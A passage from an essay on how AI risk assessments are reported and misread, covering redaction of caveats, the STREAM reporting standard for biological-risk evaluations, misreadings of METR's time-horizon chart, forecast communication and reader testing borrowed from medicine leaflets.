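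Even so, the American laws might not have covered the change from "We judge that Iraq has" to "Iraq has". Developers must explain what they redact from a document, but they only have to publish summaries, and leaving a doubt out of a summary is not obviously a redaction. Both states also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The official who removed the first-person wording in 2002 seems to have acted in good faith, and a company's editor could offer the same defence. Outsiders also could not complain without knowing which words had been removed.

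Some assessments have no public version. In California, large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and the state's public records law does not apply to these summaries. Officials may therefore know about a risk from a model that a company uses only internally, while the public has no document to read.

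Even a document published without cuts can commit a company to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important actions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be sensible while the science is unsettled, but outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a promise to consider something. New York's legislators may have had this problem in mind when they required large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. The equivalent Californian passage doesn't include those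 words.

### What a technical reader needs

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and campaigning groups. STREAM has 28 criteria, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. The criteria cover six subjects:

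- which threat the test is relevant to, and which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability
- how the testers wrote and graded the questions
- the exact model version, its active safeguards, and how the testers tried to get its best performance
- the model's scores, with uncertainty measures and the number of runs
- how people, or some other comparison, did on the same test
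- what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, how long it had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them

Researchers ask for details such as the number of questions because they affect how much a score can establish. In one of STREAM's sample answers, an evaluator states in advance that a score below 60 per cent would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting, while a higher score would call for more tests. Suppose a model scores 71 per cent. If it answered 340 of 480 questions correctly, its true rate is probably between 67 and 75 per cent, well above the threshold. If it answered 34 of 48 correctly, the range is about 57 to 82 per cent, so its true rate could be on either side of the threshold. Readers of a public report that gives only "71 per cent" cannot tell these cases apart, and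 publishing the number of questions would not help anyone build a weapon.

McCaslin and colleagues found that developers often leave out basic details. OpenAI, for example, tested its o3 model on a published set of questions about laboratory protocols, but changed them from multiple choice to open answers. That made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't compare the score with earlier ones unless they know exactly what changed. In its report on Claude 4, Anthropic described its own controlled trial of whether AI helps people plan and acquire biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues thought such a trial could be very informative, but less so if nobody outside can examine the method. Some developers have also published results only for models with safeguards active, which shows how the model behaves when the safeguards work but not what it could do if someone got round them.

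The standard's designers acknowledge its limits. It measures how well a developer reports a test, so a report on a badly designed test can still score full marks. It also gives credit only for what is in the report, even if the missing detail is easy to find in another paper. This gives researchers all the evidence in one place, but few ministers would read a report that long. STREAM therefore suits a technical annex to a shorter text.

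### What secrecy can justify

The case for withholding some details is strong. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel both treat AI help with making biological weapons as a serious risk, and a published question with a good answer could teach readers part of how to make one. Publishing a full set of test questions would also let them leak into later models' training data and spoil the test.

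But these reasons apply to less information than developers might like. McCaslin and colleagues asked biosecurity specialists and people familiar with company testing which criteria would expose something sensitive, then changed or dropped any that these people flagged. Most of the remaining criteria cover harmless details, such as the number of questions, the choice of graders and the spread of the results. For the sensitive parts, they show a sample question and answer with the pathogen and the method blacked out. The reader still learns that the question asks for a detailed protocol, that one redacted passage is about 600 words long, and that the question is of average difficulty for the test.

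Trade secrets are a weaker reason than public safety for withholding information, because they protect the company and not the reader. McCaslin and colleagues mention Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it. A reader of a Californian report should at least be able to see whether the developer withheld something as a trade secret or as a danger to the public, and may reasonably be more suspicious of trade secret claims. Secrecy also makes it more tempting to tell different audiences different things, since in the two-audience model a regulator can believe what a developer says in private on matters where the public has no reason to trust it.

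Statements of doubt rarely need to be secret. In February 2026, Anthropic told the public that its results on biological risk were ambiguous, which readers could understand without seeing the test questions. An earlier phrase such as "could not rule out" also gives an attacker nothing useful. Publishing a doubt is harder when it contains sensitive details. If a developer writes that its safeguards fail when people make requests in a certain way, it also tells attackers how to get past them. The developer can still publish the size of the problem, for example that the safeguards miss about 5 per cent of dangerous requests, without describing which ones.

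### Remedies

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer give any sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that reviewer in the public report. This is probably the most useful remedy, provided the reviewer compares the versions and states whether an expert who had read the full text would draw the same conclusions from the public one. The reviewer should also disclose who paid for the work, what they saw and how long they had. The JIC's endorsement made the dossier more persuasive but no more careful, because the JIC had helped to write it. The EU code defines an independent outsider as someone with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. This is a good standard, though a company's usual paid evaluator might not meet it.

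A list of what the developer removed helps readers who do not trust the reviewer. It has to cover rewording as well as deletion, because the most harmful changes to the Iraq estimate involved words that nobody would have classified. The team can make the list by adding a column to the numbered findings behind the summary, showing whether each result and condition can be public. Any condition that is harmless on its own but missing from the public text then needs an explanation.

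The simplest remedy is a rule that editors may cut evidence but not qualifiers.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Full | The model answered 34 of 48 questions about [a named technique for a named pathogen], or 71 per cent. A score below 60 would have been strong evidence that it cannot give expert-level help. Its true rate could be anywhere from 57 to 82 per cent, and one of our three biologists thought the questions too easy to be informative. |
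| Public, badly cut | The model scored 71 per cent on a test of laboratory knowledge, which does not show that it can give expert-level help. |
| Public, properly cut | The model answered 34 of 48 questions about a laboratory technique, or 71 per cent. We have withheld the name of the technique for public safety. A score below 60 would have been strong evidence that the model cannot give expert-level help. Its true rate could be anywhere from 57 to 82 per cent, and one of our three biologists thought the questions too easy to be informative. |

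The badly cut version is accurate but incomplete, and an executive would probably find it reassuring. Little of the original was secret, so the properly cut version is nearly as long.

Under the rule, the white paper would have kept "we judge" in some form, along with the admission of "little specific information", the Energy Department's dissent and the Air Force's footnote. The rule would not have prevented the added reference to the American homeland, so editors also need to check that the public version makes no claim missing from the full one.

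When an editor removes evidence, readers may assume that it was strong, as Butler's committee feared they would with the dossier. The public version should therefore describe how good the withheld evidence is. For example, "this claim rests on one source, whom we cannot name, and nobody has confirmed it" helps readers judge how much weight to give the claim. If the public version says only "we cannot publish our sources", they may imagine much stronger evidence.

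## Numbers and charts that circulate without their caveats

The editor of a public version has the full text and can choose which qualifiers to keep. After publication, strangers make that choice, and some of them have seen only a headline or a screenshot. This has happened to a chart by the non-profit evaluator METR. The chart first appeared in a research paper and now influences people who will never read research papers.

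### What a time horizon measures

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was hard to tell what benchmark scores meant in practice. A score of 60 per cent means little to someone who has not seen the questions, but most people have some idea of an hour's work.

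METR pays skilled people, many of them software engineers, to attempt a set of tasks, and times them. It then runs each model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's time horizon, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

A model succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, and the exponent β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026, METR (2026) put h at about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and β works out at roughly 0.6. On that curve, the model's success rate reaches 80% only for tasks that take a person about 70 minutes or less, so a firm that needs this reliability should plan around that length rather than 12 hours.

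A model that succeeds half the time can still be useful if checking its work is quick. Suppose a programmer would need 12 hours for a task, and has to do all of it if the model fails. Trying the model first saves 6 hours on average, minus the time spent checking the result. An automatic test would preserve nearly all of that saving, but if a person needs 7 hours to review the work, the firm loses an hour on average.

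Whether the failures are random also affects how much repeated attempts help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the chart, explains that GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of about two hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 per cent chance on every task, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5 per cent of the time. If it has that chance only on the mixed third, and results on the other tasks never change, the figure is about 63 per cent.

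### How the chart travelled

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe some of the chart's influence. The *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. It also helped start a campaign for slower AI development, whose supporters included Yoshua Bengio and US senator Bernie Sanders. Nguyen and Fithian presume that it convinced many people of AI's future investment returns. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting screenshots of it, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will be a big deal. An explainer, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*.

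The UN panel's executive summary also gives a doubling time but limits it to "certain software tasks". The table compares METR's findings with four less careful restatements: a news story from the radio station Coast FM, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026); an issue of the newsletter Natural 20; Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026); and the headline of Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

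| Who | Restatement | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Coast FM | AI gets "twice as good" about every seven months | The length of software tasks that models complete half the time doubled about every seven months |
| Natural 20 | Claude Opus 4.5 could "reliably complete" tasks of over 5 hours | It completed such tasks about half the time |
| Newsroom America | The original chart showed a doubling every four months | The original showed seven months, and four is a later estimate for recent models |
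| Faisal | AI can finish "a week's worth of human work" | The longest time horizon in November 2026 was 27 hours, at a 50 per cent success rate |

Faisal's figure comes from another news outlet and may refer to a different part of METR's results, but a reader of the headline can't tell whether it does. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half working days.

The four-month mistake is probably the most misleading of the four errors, though it looks trivial. Newsroom America's article is a digest of two digests of one magazine story, so the figure's date could have been dropped at several stages. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, and someone who believes the original was four months, not seven, will conclude that the pace has hardly changed. A doubling every seven months makes tasks about 3.3 times longer each year, while a doubling every 3.6 months makes them about ten times longer.

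### Kwa's list

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, published a note for METR on how people misread the measure. He began by explaining that it describes how much human work a model can replace, not how long the model can work independently, and that the model is usually much faster than a human.

Kwa also thought people overstated the precision of METR's time horizon estimates. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He saw little sense in caring whether a new model was 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the previous best.

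The figure also depends heavily on the type of work. Time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of three to seven and a half minutes on screen tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, cites a starker comparison in chess, where the same method would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. An official who hears "five hours" would be wrong to assume that the model can do an afternoon of clerical work.

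Kwa's other warnings matter most to employers. A five-hour horizon does not mean that a firm can delegate every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds 98 per cent of the time. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of automation, because a model that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways. Epoch AI adds that most jobs depend on context the model lacks. For example, a model can write a fluent reply to a job offer without having been told whether the user wants the job.

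Despite all this, Kwa stood by the trend, but he told *MIT Technology Review* that hype would "strip out all the caveats" whatever METR did.

### How far the numbers move

His doubts about precision soon proved right. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published the same month, replaced some tasks and added others, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The interval around it narrowed, but still ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55 per cent, and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. Of the 31 tasks thought to take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and had estimated the times for the rest.

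METR's March note, by Alexander Barry, tested how much the estimates depended on choices that another careful analyst might have made differently.

| Change to the method | Effect on the time horizons of recent models |
|---|---|
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Down by up to 35 per cent |
| Use only the tasks METR has kept private | Little change for most, but Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
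| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Down by 10 to 15 per cent |
| Allow for errors in the human times | Down by perhaps 30 per cent, with anything from 0 to 60 possible |

These changes mostly fell within the published intervals, which for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry thought the choice of tasks mattered more than any of the changes. The suite had only about 230 tasks, so a handful could greatly change a leading model's result.

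In one check, he altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, and its 50 per cent time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because one curve has to fit both short and long tasks. A few careless failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which keeps it above 50 per cent for longer. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50 per cent earlier. The same change almost doubled the 80 per cent horizon, to over two hours. A newspaper that ranks models by their 50 per cent horizons alone could therefore rank a model lower for making fewer careless mistakes.

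Nguyen and Fithian also found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

The doubling time is much more robust than the horizons of individual models. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon is twice as long too, but the ratio between two models stays the same and so does the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst on a technical forum, reworked the human times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. "The length of these tasks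 has been doubling every few months" is therefore a better sentence for a minister than any sentence about one model.

### November 2026

In May 2026 METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It needed longer tasks, and on 20 November it published results from a harder set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

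Even the trend Kwa defended has changed. In January he still endorsed a forecast that models would reach one month of work, or 167 hours, in 2030. Models starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months would reach it around September 2027. Changing the method has little effect on the doubling time, but progress can speed up.

A forecast given as a range held up better. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that in January she predicted the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60 per cent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. By March, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had persuaded her that this was much too conservative, although she did not take that estimate literally. The November estimate of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although it was based on new tasks.

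METR now presents the measure differently. The full title of its November post ends with "are getting harder to measure", and the post includes a section of robustness checks. METR also reports separately on work without a checkable answer. When it asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, though the best models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

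This seems to have worked better than a caveat would have. Newsroom America's headline and Faisal's both mention that models do worse on judgement, but neither gives the 50 per cent success rate. Two headlines are weak evidence, especially as the articles draw on some of the same reporting. But reporters have a reason to include a limit that has its own experiment, because the result is news.

A day later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to argue that such charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. His 26.7-hour horizon for the best models of early September was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap is worth an executive's attention, but Naam's figure is for an 80 per cent success rate, and he reconstructed it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges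 many benchmarks into one scale. METR's 27 hours is for a 50 per cent success rate and comes from its own tests. Anyone who saw both numbers that weekend could easily have taken them for the same measurement.

### The forecast cone

The public has been misreading displays of uncertainty in weather forecasts for much longer. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a white cone that widens along a storm's expected path. Forecasters size the cone from their past errors, so that the centre of the storm should stay inside it about two times in three. Emergency managers and residents use the same map.

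*Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (Broad et al., 2007) describes how residents misread the hurricane forecast cone. Some looked only at the line down the middle. When Hurricane Charley approached in August 2004, the line pointed towards Tampa, but the storm came ashore well to the south, near Punta Gorda. Many people there were surprised, even though the area was inside the cone. Other residents thought the cone showed the area the storm would damage, and that anyone outside it was safe.

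Readers who remember 4 hours 49 minutes and forget the interval resemble the people who ignored the cone. Other METR readers make the same error as those who mistook the cone for the storm itself. Natural 20 told its subscribers that the interval for Opus 4.6, then estimated at 14.5 hours, "stretches up to 98 hours", and added that this was more than two full work weeks. The interval expressed METR's uncertainty, but the newsletter treated its upper end as something the model might be able to do. Error bars on a chart therefore need a label that explains them. The Hurricane Center now prints a warning on its map that the cone "does not show the size of the storm".

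### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve very quickly. Many readers took the title as a prediction. The forecasters had chosen 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year, but their median estimates, the dates by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening, were later.

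The most likely year for an event can differ a good deal from the median year, by the end of which the event is at least 50 per cent likely to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10 per cent chance of happening in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the chance that the event happens by the end of 2027 is only 30 per cent. A government that prepares only for 2027 has an 80 per cent chance of preparing for the wrong year. A critic who says in January 2028 that the forecast was refuted because the event hasn't happened would also be wrong, since the forecast gave that outcome a 70 per cent chance.

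The group's forecasts have since moved closer to its earlier title. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their most bullish member had previously given even odds of one before 2029. In the text, they wrote that it would "likely" arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. The subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits both "likely" and the condition.

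They changed their minds largely because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone. Newsroom America reported that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic "by a factor of two".

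### Machine summaries

Many people now learn about a report from a chatbot. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested whether language models keep a text's qualifications when they summarize it. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models and looked for conclusions broader than those in the originals. The broader conclusions came from turning a finding about particular subjects into a general claim, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a description into advice.

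In the case of METR's work, "In our tests, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about half of the software tasks that took people five hours" would become "AI agents complete five-hour tasks", and then "Companies can give five-hour tasks to AI agents". Both later versions are shorter and easier to read than the first.

Several leading models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of summaries, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Overgeneralised conclusions were nearly twice as common when the researchers asked a model to avoid inaccuracies as when they simply asked for a summary. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

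Companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages are probably out of date, in either direction. A writer can still guard against all three changes by putting the condition in the claim itself. For example, "half of the five-hour software tasks" is harder to overgeneralise than "five-hour tasks" with a note about success rates two sentences later. The same applies to human editors, as with the 77 per cent figure from the hacking contest.

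### Keeping the caveat attached

Rounding is the easiest countermeasure. The minutes in "4 hours 49 minutes" suggest a precision that METR never claimed. "About 5 hours" would have been as informative, and would still have been right in January when the estimate changed to 5 hours 20 minutes. To one significant figure, Opus 4.6 was "about 10 hours" both before and after METR corrected it from 14.5 hours to 12. Rounding doesn't always keep a figure stable, since GPT-5 would still have gone from 2 hours to 4. But readers usually need to know about a correction that changes the rounded figure.

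The label should include the interval, explained in words. "About 5 hours (our uncertainty: 2 to 20)" is harder to misread than a vertical line through a dot. Experiments suggest that giving a range reduces trust in a source only slightly. The label has to give both ends of the range, because otherwise a newsletter writer will choose one.

Captions need to be inside the picture, where a screenshot will include them. For METR's chart, the title could be "Software tasks that AI completes half the time, by how long they take a skilled person", with the date and METR's name below it. Someone can still crop the image, but most people who share a chart are in a hurry and will leave the title on. The Hurricane Center's warning is also inside the image.

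METR also provides a good model for a list of claims not made. Its report on a 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers, included a table of conclusions that the trial did not support: that AI fails to speed up most developers, that it fails to help in other fields, that future tools will fail too, and that nobody could use the existing tools better. The table is more useful than a general warning to interpret results with care because it addresses particular mistakes. METR does the same on its web page about time horizons, where, for example, it answers "No" to the question of whether an eight-hour horizon means that AI can automate all jobs.

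An AI assessment could include a one-line caveat for each audience. For November's result, the public needs to know that a model cannot necessarily work unsupervised for 27 hours. Executives need to know that the people METR timed, like new hires, had little background knowledge of the projects, so the figure overstates what a model can do in place of experienced staff. Officials need to know that the tasks were mostly software tasks, and that a job is not a list of tasks with checkable answers. These caveats belong beside the chart, because a list at the end of the page will mainly reach readers who were already careful.

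A correction doesn't change screenshots that are already circulating, so it helps only people who go back to the source. METR keeps a dated log of changes on its page, which is more than many publishers do. In the entry for 3 March 2026, METR reports a mistake that affected the measurements, but not which estimates changed or by how much. An entry such as "Claude Opus 4.6: 14.5 hours, now 12" would let a journalist quickly check an old quotation. Old figures can remain even on the publisher's own page. In August 2026, METR's explanation of why some tasks always fail still gave GPT-5's time horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, seven months after the new tasks had raised the estimate to 3 hours 34 minutes.

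## Testing the text on its readers

Thomas Kwa published his list of misreadings ten months after METR's chart first appeared. Authors can often find misreadings before release by giving a draft to a few dozen people from each audience and checking what they understood. Companies that sell medicines in the European Union have had to consult patients about their leaflets since 2005, and other authors can borrow their method.

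### Four questions

Before the test, the authors pick three or four important findings from their numbered list and write down the answers they would accept. An interviewer then sees one reader at a time and asks four things about each finding:

- Where does the document cover this?
- What does it mean, in your own words?
- How likely is it, or how many people in 100 would it affect?
- What would you do about it?

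Readers can find information in a text and still not know how to act on it. Effortmark's *Usability as a legal requirement* describes a test of a leaflet that told people to keep a medical cream below 25 degrees Celsius. Participants found the instruction easily but had no idea whether it meant the fridge or an ordinary cupboard. Similarly, an executive may easily find a five-hour time horizon in an AI assessment and still not know whether to leave an agent unsupervised.

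The last question works best as a scenario. The UK medicines regulator's *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers* requires open questions that let people imagine themselves in a particular situation. In tests of an AI assessment, the situation should differ by audience. A parent might be choosing an app for a child, and an official might be deciding whether to keep a safeguard.

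Test readers should come from all four audiences (the public, policymakers, executives and researchers), and none should have drafted or reviewed the text. Raynor et al., in *Clinical Trial Results Summary for Laypersons*, tested a summary on people with a range of health literacy and on a group with higher education. They showed it on a screen because the public would read such summaries on a website.

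Tests of AI assessments should also include a first step that leaflet tests lack, in which the interviewer lets people read for as long as they normally would, takes the document away, and asks what they learned. Asking readers where the report covers a caveat reveals that there is one, and Dutch members of parliament, who read about a quarter of a policy text, would often never have looked for it.

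### The medicine-leaflet standard

EU law requires a medicine's package leaflet to reflect consultations with patients to ensure that it is "legible, clear and easy to use". The company may use any method it can justify. Most of the detail on testing comes from an example in a 2009 European Commission guideline, which the Kosovo Medicines Agency (2025) reproduces. Croatia's regulator, HALMED, still relies on the guideline in its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026). A new EU medicines law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), and the compromise text published by the Council of the EU (2026) keeps this requirement.

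In the Commission's example, a company first tries its questions on three to six people. It then tests the leaflet on ten, revises it, and repeats this with new people until a group of ten does well enough. It tests ten more to confirm the result. Each person answers 12 to 15 questions in at most 45 minutes. The questions use different words from the leaflet, so that nobody can answer by matching phrases.

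A text passes if 90 per cent of readers find each piece of information and 90 per cent of those understand it. Together that makes 81 per cent, which the guideline treats as 16 readers out of 20. At least 16 must find and understand the answer to each question, so a high score on storage can't make up for a low one on side effects.

The method also works on documents other than leaflets. Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2011), in *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet make it...*, revised the information sheet for a leukaemia trial after testing it on members of the public. They then gave 116 other people either the old sheet or the new one. Of those with the old sheet, 15 per cent could find and understand all 21 key points, against 66 per cent of those with the new one. Most of the improvement was in finding information. For example, 24 of the 55 people with the old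 sheet could find the trial's purpose, compared with 54 of the 61 with the new one. One of the researchers directs a company that sells such tests, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

Revision can also create new problems. In an earlier study by the same team, *Performance-based readability testing of participant information for a Phase 3 IVF trial*, a rewrite raised the share of people who found and understood everything from 10 to 50 per cent. People misunderstood fewer points after the rewrite, but the number of points they failed to find went up. A team that rewrites a caveat therefore has to test it again on new readers.

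For an AI assessment, the standard would force authors to agree on what their key findings mean and show whether readers can find a caveat. It has limits even for medicines. In the first test of the leukaemia sheet, 18 of the 21 questions got at least 16 correct answers from the 20 readers, but only three readers answered all 21 correctly. A report could therefore meet the standard on each caveat while most readers missed at least one. The Commission was also still reporting shortcomings in leaflets in 2017, according to the European Parliament's *Medicinal products for human use* (2017).

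When readers of a leaflet are asked "what would you do?", there is usually a right answer, such as calling a doctor. The question is a weaker test of an AI assessment, because two legislators who understand the assessment perfectly may still vote differently. Bogucka and colleagues therefore left the decision to their participants and scored the reasons they gave in their emails. An email that could have applied to any AI system scored 1, and a specific one with varied arguments scored 5. An assessment team can do the same, provided it checks separately that the reasons rest on a correct reading.

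The 16-out-of-20 threshold is also too strict for probabilities, since most people's estimates miss the official range even when it is printed beside the word. A more useful test is whether a reader's number falls on the right side of their decision threshold, as the cost-loss rule suggests. Under the guideline, testing in one language is normally sufficient. But the UN panel's summary exists in six languages, and people interpret probability words differently across languages, so at least the sentences containing those words need a test in each.

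### How many readers

Ten readers are enough to find most serious faults. If a sentence confuses one person in four, the chance that it will confuse at least one of ten readers is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94 per cent. Ten readers are too few to measure how common the confusion is, and even 20 give only a rough estimate.

| Share of all readers who would answer correctly | Chance that at least 16 of 20 do |
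|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 24 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 96 per cent |

A sentence that 30 per cent of readers misunderstand will pass the test about one time in four. A good text will also sometimes fail. If 90 per cent of readers would answer each of 15 questions correctly, and the questions are independent, the document passes only about half the time.

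A team that wants to publish a score needs more people. The 95 per cent margin of error for a share p among n readers is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 40 per cent of 50 readers interpret a sentence correctly, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the true share could be between 26 and 54 per cent.

Comparing two wordings takes more still. Suppose a team wants to know whether printing ranges beside probability words would help its own readers as much as it helped Budescu's, whose matching answers rose from about 27 to about 40 per cent. If a and b are the two shares and m is their average, the number of readers needed in each group is

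n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (b − a)²

The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. With 0.27 and 0.40, the result is 206 readers in each group, or 412 in total. A gap as wide as that between the leukaemia sheets, from 15 to 66 per cent, would need only about 14 in each. Interviews can therefore show that a complete rewrite worked, but choosing between two ways of printing "likely" usually needs an online survey.

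### One finding for four audiences

In an invented trial, 12 of 40 novices finish a technical task with AI help, and 6 of another 40 finish it without. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −3 to +33. Each of the bad versions below has some basis in these numbers.

| Reader | Bad version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Public (headline) | AI doubles beginners' success at a technical task | More beginners finished a technical task with AI, but the trial was too small to show that AI was the reason |
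| Policymaker (paragraph) | The trial found no statistically significant difference between novices with and without AI. | Of 40 beginners with AI help, 12 finished a technical task, against 6 of 40 without it. The results fit anything from 3 fewer successes per 100 beginners with AI to 33 more, so they do not show that AI makes no difference. If the real gain is 15 per 100, a trial with about 120 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. |
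| Executive (line) | AI adds 15 points to beginners' completion rate. | Even with AI, 28 of 40 beginners failed the task, and the trial was too small to show whether AI helped. |
| Researcher (entry) | Novice uplift 2.0× (n = 80) | Randomised trial, 40 novices per group, one task. Completed: 12 (30%) with AI, 6 (15%) without. Difference +15 points (95% interval −3 to +33), ratio 2.0 (0.8 to 4.8). Model version, prompts and time limit in the annex. |

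To test the headline, an interviewer can ask members of the public how many beginners in 100 would finish the task with AI, and how sure the researchers are that AI helped. The researchers' answers are "about 30" and "not sure". The bad headline gives no starting figure to double, so the guesses of people who saw it will vary widely. It also gives them no reason to doubt that AI helped.

The bad paragraph for policymakers would fail when officials restate it, because many will say that AI made no difference. The scenario question would then show how this misreading affects their decisions. An official who would drop a safeguard because of this trial has overlooked the possibility of 33 extra successes per 100.

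A tester could ask an executive to imagine 20 new employees and give the smallest number of extra completions worth planning for. Someone who read the bad line will probably say three, which is 15 per cent of 20. The intended answer is zero.

Researchers should try to work out from the technical entry whether the result is compatible with no effect. They can't if the entry gives only a ratio, because 2 successes against 1 give the same ratio as 40 against 20. The first would be very weak evidence of an effect, and the second would be much stronger.

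The better versions need testing too. Some people may take "too small to show that AI was the reason" to mean that AI did nothing, and the team would then have to reword it.

### An audit before the interviews

Three checks need no readers, so a team should finish them before recruiting anyone.

1. Every probability word has a number. The team searches every layer for words such as "likely", "may" and "could", and puts a range beside each one or admits that nobody can estimate it.
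2. No layer is more certain than the one below. Someone lines up the headline, summary sentence, chapter passage and annex entry for each finding. Certainty that nothing happened counts too, so "no difference" fails if the annex gives an interval from −3 to +33.
3. Every caveat that would change a decision appears in the outer layer. For each caveat in the annex, the team asks whether any of the four audiences would decide differently without it.

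Two trials from February 2026 would have benefited from testing their text on readers. One of them, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), followed 153 novices for eight weeks as they worked on laboratory tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 novices with AI completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. But when the researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

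A journalist could take two opposite headlines from the abstract, "AI no help to amateur virus-makers" and "AI boosts amateur virus-makers by 40 per cent". The second check would also catch a smaller problem. The researchers call the improvement "positive but uncertain" in the body, but in the abstract's concluding lines they describe "a modest performance benefit" without mentioning the uncertainty. The abstract gives the interval a few sentences earlier, where a hurried reader may skip it.

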